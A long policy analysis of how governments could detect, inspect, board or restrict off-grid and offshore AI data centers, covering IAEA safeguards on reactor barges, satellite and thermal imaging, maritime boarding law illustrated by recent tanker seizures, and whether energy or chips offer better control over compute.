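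A reactor could go without compulsory safeguards if one of the two countries had nuclear weapons. Suppose a Russian crew ran a Russian-flagged barge 50 miles off Indonesia. Safeguards would be compulsory under Indonesia's agreement but voluntary under Russia's. If Indonesia decided that its agreement did not apply that far offshore, neither country would have to admit inspectors.

On the high seas, no coastal state is responsible for safeguards, so the duty would normally fall on the flag state. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands all have comprehensive agreements, so a reactor ship under one of their flags should be subject to safeguards. But all three use a simplified arrangement for countries with almost no nuclear material, and would have to set up proper nuclear material accounting before the ship sailed. Inspectors would also need a way to reach the ship. A barge with an American,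 Russian or Chinese flag, crew and fuel would have no compulsory safeguards on the high seas.

Countries outside the NPT are another exception. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. According to the IAEA study, such a country does not have to accept safeguards on a reactor that it builds and fuels entirely by itself, but foreign suppliers normally insist on inspections of the reactors they sell. Under a special 2008 arrangement, India can buy foreign reactors if it places them under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors might therefore have access to a reactor barge that India imported but not to one that it built and fueled itself.

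### What the IAEA would not ask about

Where safeguards apply, the IAEA would learn the location and capacity of an off-grid data center's power plant before it opened. The description of the plant's purpose might mention the computers. But the agency has to protect commercial secrets, so other governments would probably learn little from the reports it receives.

The agreement does not cover how the electricity is used. A company could use it to train a model for cyberattacks, and the IAEA would still report that the nuclear material was in peaceful use, because none of it had gone into a weapon. An inspector who suspected that the computers were dangerous would have no authority to examine them or shut down the reactor.

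### Could a supplier forbid some uses of the power?

Supplier governments can refuse an export licence, and they often keep rights over nuclear material after they sell it. Australia sells uranium only to countries it has a nuclear agreement with, and sets conditions on enriching the uranium to high levels, reprocessing it or passing it on. ASNO lists 25 such agreements, none with Indonesia. If the Russian barge ran on Australian uranium, Australia could object to its delivery.

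These rights can last for decades. In May 2025 the US government approved the transfer of spent fuel from an Australian research reactor to a French reprocessing plant, according to the Federal Register (2025). Australia needed US permission because the fuel was still subject to US conditions. Officials had to find that the transfer would not be "inimical to the common defense and security", the test US law also sets for reactor exports.

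Some agreements already restrict what a buyer may do with nuclear power. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), a treaty with Australia, bans the use of nuclear items "in any way to further any military purpose". It makes an exception for a military base that draws power from a civil network, since nobody can trace electricity on a shared grid to one reactor. An off-grid reactor that powered a military AI data center would not fit that exception, so leaving the grid could bring the site under the ban. A lawyer might argue, however, that powering computers is only an indirect military use.

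The ban would not affect a civilian company that trained a dangerous model. To cover that case, the two governments would have to add a condition about AI, such as requiring the data center to report large training runs. They could probably do this without a new treaty, because the British-Australian treaty lets them agree on additional terms.

A condition about AI in a reactor sale would probably be lawful if both sides accepted it. The NPT does not oblige any country to sell a particular reactor, and buyers have accepted conditions that go beyond the treaty. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, even though the NPT allows both. An AI condition would be much further from the usual purpose of these agreements. A buyer might object that it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and that the NPT gives its members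 a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination".

The supplier's law could be a bigger obstacle, because officials need a legal basis for refusing a licence. The American test is broad enough to cover an AI project that threatened national security, and courts rarely overrule the government on such questions. The test would be harder to use against a project that was only careless about safety. A supplier would also have trouble adding conditions to an old agreement, because the buyer would have to consent.

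Someone would then have to check that the buyer was keeping its promise. IAEA inspectors have neither the authority nor the expertise to examine AI training, so the supplier would need its own inspectors or reliable monitoring equipment on the chips. It would also need a way to respond to a violation. This would be easy under the Russian model, because the supplier's own crew would run the reactor. After an outright sale, the supplier could withhold fuel, but that would take effect slowly. A right to demand the barge's return would be stronger in principle, but the host would still have to let tugs in to collect it.

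## Could satellites find a large off-grid data center?

Satellites would very probably find a gigawatt data center that made its own power on land or near a coast, because a power plant that size is hard to miss. Thousands of small units spread over the open ocean would be much harder to find. In either case, images could suggest that a site was full of computers and give a rough idea of how much power it could use, but they couldn't show what the computers were doing.

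### How much heat a gigawatt leaves behind

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a facility that draws 1.1 GW has to get rid of 1.1 GW of heat for as long as it runs. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by 1°C takes about 4.1 million joules, and a watt is one joule per second. If the cooling water leaves 7°C warmer than it came in, the flow has to be:

1,100,000,000 ÷ (4,100,000 × 7) ≈ 38 cubic metres a second

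That would fill an Olympic swimming pool in a little over a minute.

Reactors on board would triple the heat to about 3.3 GW. The 2.2 GW they cannot convert to electricity goes directly into the sea, and the other 1.1 GW follows after the computers turn it into heat. Carrying all of it away at the same 7°C rise would take about 115 cubic metres of seawater a second. A gas plant also wastes half or more of its fuel's energy, but much of that leaves through the exhaust stack. Wind and wave generators add almost no heat of their own.

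Whether a satellite can detect the warm water depends largely on how concentrated it is. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a 2006 study that used satellite images to follow the warm plume from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 km. That plant generates about 5,900 MW and, at 33% efficiency, releases about 12 GW of waste heat from one point on the shore. A harbor full of reactor barges would release a bit more than a quarter as much, which satellites could probably still detect in calm water.

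An offshore wind farm with computers on its platforms, by contrast, would spread its 1.1 GW of heat over roughly 425 square kilometres. That is about 2.6 watts per square metre, a little over 1% of average sunlight. Teague and colleagues doubt that satellites would detect the heat from a 150 to 200 MW cluster on the seabed off most open coasts, because the warming at the surface would be smaller than the sea's natural variation. But their cluster gets its power by cable from shore, whereas an off-grid site needs its own power plant, which is usually much easier to spot than warm water.

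### What each sensor can detect

| Method | Detail | Frequency | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical images | 30–50 cm commercial; 10 m free | Free images every few days; commercial ones to order | Cloud and darkness |
| Thermal infrared | 3.5 m at best; 100 m from Landsat; about 1 km for accurate sea temperature | To order; every 8 days; about daily | Cloud; few sharp sensors |
| Radar | Under 1 m commercial; about 20 m free | Free images every 6 to 12 days in covered areas | Shows shapes, not heat; cannot see underwater |
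| Nitrogen dioxide maps | About 5 km | Daily | Cloud, other polluters, clean turbines |
| Ship tracking | A ship's reported position | Minutes to hours | Ships can switch off or falsify their signals |

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, and at 50 cm per pixel their images let an analyst identify most of the large equipment at a data center, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Identifying small cooling fans takes 30 cm or better. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so checking one campus is cheap, but imaging a million square kilometres of ocean once would cost at least $15 million.

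Thermal sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, day or night. The British company SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can pick out individual pieces of hot machinery, but Teague and colleagues explain that it works at the wrong wavelengths to measure the sea's absolute temperature. Instruments that can measure it have much larger pixels, so they show less detail.

High-resolution thermal coverage is also still limited. SatVu's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. The company wants ten or more satellites within two to three years (Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer*). Hydrosat (2026) has announced a constellation that would take high-resolution thermal images of broad areas every day.

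Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Steel hulls and turbine towers show up well against water. Analysts often compare radar images with signals from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio beacons that larger ships must carry. The nonprofit Global Fishing Watch did this for 2017 to 2021 and found that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels, and about a quarter of transport and energy vessels, were missing from public tracking. Because so many ships are untracked, a missing AIS signal proves little by itself.

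Nitrogen dioxide maps are useful mainly for finding dirty power plants. In 2019 Steffen Beirle and colleagues at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Chemistry put the detection limit for a single source at about 0.11 kg of nitrogen oxides per second, or 0.03 kg in ideal conditions. Those rates equal roughly 3,800 and 1,000 tons a year. The NAACP's estimate for 27 of xAI's trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven, 1,700 tons a year, falls between the two. The permitted plant on the same site is allowed to emit only 423 tons a year, so it would probably be undetectable even though it is more than twice as powerful. A ship-based plant that emitted everything the international rules allow, about 21,000 tons a year, would be easy to detect unless it sat in a busy shipping lane.

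### Finding the power plant

Gas turbines on land are easy to count in optical images because they stand outdoors in rows and have round exhaust stacks. At sea, fuel tankers would reveal a site at least as clearly as its generators would. A gigawatt site running on liquefied natural gas would need a delivery from a tanker nearly 300 metres long about every three weeks, and anyone tracking the tanker by its beacon or in radar images would learn where it unloaded.

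A wind farm with a hundred or more large turbines is impossible to hide from radar or optical satellites, but it would be harder to tell that the farm was powering computers. Aikido's design puts the data halls inside the floating platforms, so from above the farm might look much like one that sends its power ashore.

A moored nuclear barge emits no smoke, but the one ABS describes is 172 metres long and needs a berth, guards and a lot of cooling water. Sixteen of them in one harbor would be obvious in any good optical image. An analyst might still mistake them for a power station serving a city or a mine, which is what Russia builds such barges for.

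Scattered wave-powered units are the hardest to find. Panthalassa's units float mostly underwater. Each planned 200-kilowatt unit would need only about seven litres of seawater a second for cooling if the water warmed by 7°C, which is too little warm water for a satellite to detect. A high-resolution optical or radar image could show a unit if the satellite operator knew where to point, but public images of the open ocean are sparse compared with those of land and coasts.

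A satellite internet provider could find the units more easily by their data link than by their heat, because it has to know where its customers' terminals are to serve them. A government with authority over the provider could ask for a list of those locations. The government could also count units as they left the factory.

### Recognizing a data center

Most searches start with a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, then using images to work out the details. When reporters wrote that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched the county for newly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft campuses in Ohio by chance while looking for one of Meta's.

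Once the researchers have a candidate site, they look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, because a warehouse or factory rarely has all three. A permanently off-grid campus might not have the usual substation, but it would have a power plant.

Epoch AI estimates a site's size by counting its cooling units. It uses the number and size of their fans to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, then infers the power of the computers inside. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

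Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity at only two sites, and its estimates were nearly perfect at both. Where it had a different figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, and misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, which they rejected as unrealistic for its size.

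xAI's Colossus 2 provides a useful check from a campus with its own gas plant. Its owner disclosed three phases with a total of at least 830 MW of server power in a stock-market filing. Epoch AI scales this up to 946 MW of IT load to include networking and other equipment. Its count of cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW and its count of turbines about 900 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Both are within about 10% of the figure based on the filing. This is encouraging, but it was not a blind test, since the researchers used the filing and the images together.

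Estimating a data center's size from its cooling equipment would mostly not work at sea. A floating data center can pass its heat to seawater through exchangers inside the hull, so there may be no fans to count. Analysts would have to estimate its size from the generators, as in the turbine count at Colossus 2, or from the hull's dimensions.

The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are, or how much power they use. They were right about the chips, but Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power, at least for large campuses with outdoor cooling.

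Finding an unknown site without a tip is harder, and Epoch AI's accuracy figures are little help in estimating how well it would work. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably pick out even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. There seems to be no published false-positive rate for such a search. Suppose a program checked 10,000 large industrial sites, ten of which were secret data centers, and wrongly flagged just 1% of the others. Someone would have to investigate about 100 false alarms along with the ten real sites.

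Bitcoin mines are especially likely to cause false alarms because they are also large buildings full of hot computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for sites that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because AI chips run constantly. That might rule out a factory that does less work at night, but Bitcoin mines and ordinary cloud data centers can run constantly too. According to the same paper, satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centers from others.

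### Checking claims from above

Satellites are better at checking a company's claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from May 2024 to November 2025. The developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

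This also works in countries where developers disclose less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a campus in Inner Mongolia with about 170 MW of IT load, from land clearing in October 2023 onward. The researchers judged that a building was running when they saw colored smears on its cooling fans. Spinning fans leave these smears because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. The researchers also looked for cars parked outside and water vapor above the cooling towers.

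Thermal images can show more directly whether equipment is running. The Southern Environmental Law Center flew a photographer over xAI's first Memphis site in an airplane, and images from a handheld thermal camera showed more than 30 gas turbines operating (Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*). The Federation of American Scientists later counted 12 turbines there in a satellite image from October 2025, by which time the company was allowed up to 15.

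The news outlet Floodlight used a thermal drone to film xAI's turbines at Southaven in late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the Environmental Protection Agency had reiterated that such turbines need permits. The footage showed at least 15 running, according to DroneXL (2026), and is now on the lawsuit page of the plaintiffs' lawyers. An ordinary photograph could have shown how many turbines were there, but not as clearly which ones were hot. A drone has to fly close to its target, so it would be far less practical for a site a hundred miles offshore.

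Thermal satellite images can show some of what is running at an industrial site. SatVu (2025) published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows which cooling units and transformers were active and which were idle. SatVu called the image "near-real-time" when it released it in December 2025, but the image was probably at least two years old, because the company's only satellite at the time had stopped working two years earlier. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 detected a Cuban refinery operating two days before the government announced the refinery's first products. It also estimates that a large Australian gas-export plant was running at 50% of capacity, but gives no operator's figures for comparison.

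Even a perfect thermal image would not show what the chips are being used for, which is the most important question for AI oversight. A chip gives off heat whether it is training a model, answering users or forecasting the weather. Epoch AI often has to infer even the type of chip from the site's owner and opening date. It lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 based on announced deals, not satellite images.

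### What shipyards, permits and chip sales add

Regulators can learn about a site from its air permit before there is anything to photograph, and satellite images then show whether the company built what it said it would. But plans change, and many countries publish much less than the United States does.

A large offshore project would also be visible during construction. The first hull for Russia's new nuclear barges took more than three years to go from keel-laying in China to arrival in St Petersburg. Teague and colleagues consider construction and maintenance the best times to detect a seabed data center, because it would need pressure vessels from a fairly small group of shipyards and a power cable laid by one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships. A floating off-grid site would not need the cable ship, but it would still need hulls, generators and regular visits. Meta had 419 unexpected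 interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, so a large offshore cluster would probably need technicians aboard or boats coming and going.

Investigators can use chip sales to estimate total computing capacity, then compare it with the capacity of the sites they know about. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably in data centers that nobody has hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest.

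That interval is far too wide to reveal one missing gigawatt. At Colossus 2's density, a gigawatt of IT load would power the equivalent of about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million, so the missing site would account for at most 8% of it. Records of individual sales would be much more useful, since they could show who had bought a million chips without an obvious place to put them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining these supplier records with infrared images and inspections of suspect sites. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments declare and decide where to send inspectors.

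## When may a state board, seize or shut down an offshore data center?

A foreign warship normally needs the flag state's permission to board a data center on the high seas, and dangerous AI training is not among the exceptions. Navies have boarded a series of sanctioned oil tankers since late 2025, mostly because the ships seemed to have false flags or none, but they would not have that justification for boarding a properly registered data center. Governments have much more power over a data center that is moored near a coast or comes into port.

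### Boarding a foreign ship

A state's simplest option is to ask the flag state for permission. On December 20, 2025, US forces intercepted the tanker *Centuries* with the permission of Panama, its flag state, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Liberia or the Marshall Islands could do the same for a data center flying its flag.

A warship may board a ship without permission under Article 110 of the Law of the Sea convention, the "right of visit", if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or unauthorized broadcasting, or to suspect that the ship has no nationality or actually has the same nationality as the warship. Just Security's *Was the Visit and Seizure of the Skipper* explains that the right also applies in other countries' EEZs, but not in their territorial seas. If the suspicion proves wrong, the warship's government may owe compensation.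 At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius for computing capacity, a week's shutdown of a 50 MW barge would cost about $11 million.

None of these suspicions concerns what a ship's computers are doing. A ship whose data center was used to steal money from banks ashore would probably not count as a pirate ship, because piracy generally means attacking another ship or an aircraft. Warships and government ships on noncommercial service are also immune from boarding, so foreign states could not lawfully inspect a data center aboard a navy ship without consent.

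The UN Security Council can override the flag state. In 2016 it let countries inspect ships off Libya that they suspected of breaking an arms embargo, provided they first tried to get the flag state's consent. It could authorize similar inspections of an AI project if it decided that the project threatened international peace. But the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are, can each veto a resolution.

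### Near the coast and in port

A coastal state may inspect or close a data center moored in its EEZ if the facility counts as an installation. It can also set a safety zone of up to 500 metres around the installation, but it has less power over ships outside that zone. In 2013 Russia seized the Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* after a protest at an Arctic oil platform. An arbitration tribunal ruled the seizure unlawful and later ordered Russia to pay the Netherlands about €5.4 million.

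A drifting wave-powered unit might take energy from an EEZ without permission and then leave. The convention lets a coastal state chase an offender onto the high seas if the pursuit begins in the state's own waters and is not interrupted. The pursuer must first give a stop signal that can be seen or heard from the other ship, and it is unclear how this would work with a unit with no crew.

Foreign ships passing through the territorial sea have some protection from arrest, but not if a crime on board has consequences ashore, according to the Centre for International Law's *1982 UNCLOS Excerpts* (2015). Article 25 of the convention also lets a country enforce its conditions for entering port, which could include handing over records of how a data center used its chips. Moored barges are the easiest to control. Seatrium's 30 MW design has no engine, according to MarineLink's *Bureau Veritas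 Gives Blessing to Seatrium’s 30MW Floating Data Center* (2026), so officials could keep it in port just by stopping tugs from towing it away.

### Missiles for Yemen, centrifuges for Libya

Governments have faced a similar problem with weapons cargoes. On December 9, 2002, the Spanish frigate *Navarra* intercepted the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea. The ship was registered in Cambodia, but accounts differ on whether it was flying the Cambodian flag, according to Ahlström's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2005). The boarding party found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles under sacks of cement, and Spain handed the ship to the United States. Yemen then said it had bought the missiles, and the US government let the delivery go ahead because no law prohibited the sale. Doubts about the ship's nationality had justified searching it but not keeping its cargo.

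Less than six months later, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), under which countries cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials. Its 2003 principles commit members to letting other countries board their ships "under the appropriate circumstances", searching suspect vessels in their own waters and keeping their ports from being used for such cargo, according to the US government summary *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2003). It began with 11 countries. By June 2018, 105 countries and the Holy See had endorsed the principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, but China has not joined.

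The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) creates no new right to board because its principles are a political promise, not a treaty. Members use the authority they already have over their own ships, ports and waters. On the high seas, the flag state still decides whether other states may board its ships.

Governments can sometimes stop a ship with its owner's consent, as they did with the *BBC China* in October 2003. American and British intelligence agencies learned that the German-owned ship was carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya. The German government asked the owner to divert it, and the owner sent it to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts. US officials later disagreed about whether the PSI deserved the credit. The owner's home government got the ship into port without a confrontation at sea, and the US government could try the same approach with an American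 company's data center.

Starting in 2004, the United States also signed boarding agreements with several flag states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Under the Liberian agreement, if Liberia acknowledges a boarding request but does not answer it within two hours, the United States may treat the silence as consent. These agreements cover only shipments related to weapons of mass destruction.

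### The tanker boardings of 2025 and 2026

The recent campaign against sanctioned tankers has tested how far a government can go without the flag state's help.

| Tanker | Boarded | By | Ground claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skipper* | December 10, 2025 | United States | US warrant; Guyana denied registering it | Seized with its oil |
| *Centuries* | December 20, 2025 | United States | Panama's consent | Intercepted |
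| *Marinera* | January 7, 2026 | United States | US warrant; no valid flag | Seized; Russia objected |
| *Tagor* | May 31, 2026 | France | Suspected false flag | Seized |
| *Smyrtos* | June 14, 2026 | Britain | Suspected sanctions violations | Still held in early December |
| *Soufia 1* | December 1, 2026 | EU naval force | Suspected lack of a flag | Confirmed flagless, then released |

The *Skipper* was carrying 1.6 million barrels of Venezuelan crude. Just Security considers the boarding clearly lawful because Guyana denied that the ship was on its register, but the seizure is more doubtful. The convention is fairly clear about what a country may do with a pirate ship, but it does not cover what a country may do with a stateless ship after boarding it. On the broad view, the boarding country can apply its own laws, since otherwise no country would have full authority over the ship. Some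 countries claim much narrower powers, limited to matters such as safety or fishing. Many lawyers also doubt that American sanctions justify a seizure at sea without a Security Council resolution.

If Congress made unreported training runs a crime, the US Coast Guard could enforce that law aboard a stateless data center under the broad view, but under the narrow view it might only be able to check that the vessel was safe.

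The *Marinera*, formerly the *Bella 1*, was a harder case. Guyana had cancelled its registration. But while US forces pursued the ship across the Atlantic, the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and Russia gave the ship temporary permission to fly that flag. The United States seized it anyway. Russia accused the United States of violating the Law of the Sea convention, according to Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile.

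Article 92 of the convention (text reproduced by IMOA) bars a ship from changing its flag during a voyage unless its ownership is really transferred or its registry changes. The Lowy Institute sees the *Marinera*'s change of flag as exactly what this rule was meant to prevent. But McLaughlin, in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, finds the seizure hard to justify on the public evidence. He argues that Russia seems to have registered the ship under its own law, and that other countries cannot reject a registration just because the ship has weak ties to its flag state. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience can count as stateless, but US officials did not say whether they were relying on this rule.

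McLaughlin's view seems stronger unless the United States had unpublished evidence. Under that view, the owner of a data center in trouble might escape boarding by finding a government willing to register it quickly. Just Security has assessed the *Marinera* seizure under the law of naval warfare, which applies only in armed conflict. In a war, a data center that helped an enemy choose targets would be much easier to capture lawfully.

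European governments had seized nine suspected shadow-fleet tankers in 2026 by late June, according to GDN Online (2026), and more than a dozen by early December. The EU's naval missions follow a milder "stop and release" policy, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Inspects Sanctioned Tanker as It Increases Pressure on Shadow Fleet*. Spanish commandos boarded the *Soufia 1* about 70 nautical miles off Oman, found that it had no valid flag, and let it continue. The naval force can still pass what it learned to officials at the ship's destination, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026). The same approach would make sense for a stateless data center that had to come into port for repairs.

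Holding a ship can be harder than boarding it. The *Smyrtos* has been anchored off Weymouth, England, for more than five months with 113,000 tonnes of Russian crude aboard, and the British government has not settled who would pay to unload it (Schuler, 2026, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*). A seized data center's contents would be less dangerous, but its owner would lose more from the delay. If the $850 million of chips on a 50 MW barge lost value evenly over five years, five months at anchor would cost the owner about $70 million.

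On December 4, 2026, more than 20 countries agreed in Paris to board more shadow-fleet tankers. The agreement gives them no new legal authority, and the United States was not listed as a supporter, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* reports that they will still have trouble with tankers properly registered in Russia, whose navy has begun escorting some of them. A data center under the Russian or Chinese flag could be just as hard to board, even if the law allowed it.

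### What an agreement on AI would need

AI chips are not weapons of mass destruction, so the PSI and the American boarding agreements do not cover them. A government might argue that a model for designing pathogens is "related material", but this would be a very broad reading of the principles. The agreements also deal with shipments, whereas a data center's chips are part of its own equipment.

The United States could ask Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands to extend their boarding agreements to computing. In November 2025 the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, announced that the EU wanted similar advance agreements with flag states for boarding tankers, according to Agence Europe's *EU wants to conclude agreements*. An agreement on AI would have to define what justifies a boarding, perhaps evidence from satellite images and chip sales that a vessel was hiding a large training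 run. It would also have to set a deadline for the flag state's answer, protect trade secrets, and specify whether inspectors could switch off the computers or only examine them.

Owners could move to the registry of a country that had not signed. A Security Council resolution could bind those countries too. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups, but it does not authorize boardings. A first resolution on AI could similarly require countries to register and inspect large data centers under their flags. That would be easier to agree on than letting foreign navies board them.

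If a court decided that Panthalassa's drifting units were not ships, an agreement written only for ships might not cover them, and the right of visit would not clearly apply either. The United States could still act against an American-owned unit under its own law, but other countries would have a weaker claim.

Once aboard, a team could stop the computing by cutting the power, but it might not learn what the computers had been doing, because the owner could encrypt the drives or erase them remotely. CCDCOE's *Law of the sea*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence center, raises the question of whether a state could carry out a visit by cyber means. Even if it could, copying a company's models would go far beyond checking a ship's nationality.

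### Cutting off supplies

A government can often pressure a data center without boarding it, because it can close its ports or give orders to its own companies under domestic law alone. In January 2026, Germany kept the tanker *Tavian* out of the Baltic because of forged identifiers and faulty documents, according to gCaptain.

The results with tankers have been mixed. The British government estimates that sanctions by Britain and its partners have made about 200 shadow-fleet vessels stop trading or stay at anchor, and that tankers under British sanctions loaded 28% less oil in the following year. But sanctioned tankers carried 69% of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October, Schuler reports.

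Data centers at sea depend on more specialized services. MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) reports that a Japanese group designed its floating data center for ports because access, data links and independent power are still hard to arrange offshore. Refusing insurance would probably work best before construction, when the owner still needs a loan.

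A government could stop fuel deliveries to a gas-powered site. For wave-powered units, the obvious option is to cut the satellite link, which would immediately end an inference business. But a vessel training a model on its own chips could keep working and carry the trained model home, and some owners might switch to a satellite company in another country.

### Boarding a vessel with a reactor

A reactor would make boarding more dangerous, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The reactors on the barge in the ABS concept would produce about 200 MW of heat. They would still give off around 13 MW right after a shutdown and about 1 MW a day later. Newer designs can remove this heat without electricity for some time, but a boarding team that cut the wrong cable or damaged a pump could still cause a serious accident.

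The navy would therefore need the reactor's operators to stay at their posts, or would need to bring its own people who knew the design. It would also need somewhere to take the vessel. The convention requires foreign ships with nuclear power or nuclear cargo to carry special documents and take extra precautions in the territorial sea, and a port might refuse a reactor seized in a dispute. If the supplier's crew ran the plant, it would probably be safest to persuade the supplier's government to order a shutdown before anyone tried to board.

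## Is energy a better point of control over AI compute than chips?

Chips are the better point of control for deciding who gets a large amount of computing power, because only a handful of companies make them, while almost anyone can generate electricity. Energy is more useful for noticing a big site and for stopping one that is already running. Today's chip controls have a large gap, though, because they mainly target China. An American company that takes a campus in Texas off the grid can buy its chips without an export licence.

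### Four criteria from 2024

Most proposals to regulate AI through its hardware start from the case Sastry and colleagues made in 2024, which rests on four properties of compute. Compute is detectable, it is excludable (a government can keep particular people from getting chips), it is quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, fabrication and lithography (printing circuits onto silicon with light). In this argument, energy is mainly a clue to where the chips are.

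Since then, the biggest sites have become easier to detect as they have grown. Compute has become harder to measure, because the usual measure, arithmetic speed, leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

US policy has mostly moved away from broad oversight. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

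### One lithography company and three turbine makers

Advanced chips have the most concentrated supply chain of anything a data center needs. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips by common estimates. Chip design is more competitive. For example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it develops with Google in the third quarter of 2026. But TSMC makes those too, so a buyer who avoids Nvidia rarely avoids TSMC.

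Large gas turbines come closest to this among energy equipment. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make around three quarters of them, and all three are based in countries that already cooperate on export controls. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company's backlog had reached that level by July 2026 and that it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The backlog is about equal to all the on-site gas power that data center developers were planning worldwide, according to BloombergNEF.

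However, a developer who can't get a large turbine can use small generators like Meta's in El Paso, trailer-mounted turbines like xAI's, used turbines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. The queue for large turbines therefore makes off-grid power slower and more expensive, but it doesn't let a government shut out one buyer.

Sanctions have failed to keep turbines out of a territory before. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, European sanctions barred Siemens from supplying power plants there. Siemens sold four turbines for a plant elsewhere in Russia, and in 2017 it found that its customer had moved all four to Crimea, where they went into service the next year. A turbine also lasts for decades, so one that gets past the controls is useful for much longer than a smuggled chip.

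### How well are chip controls working?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the change could permit exports of up to a million chips.

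Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers also got about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The smuggled total would be about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3% of the world's. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so legal H200 sales could eventually supply more computing power than smuggling did through 2025.

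The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is discovered, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases account for most of the chips in its list of allegations. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China.

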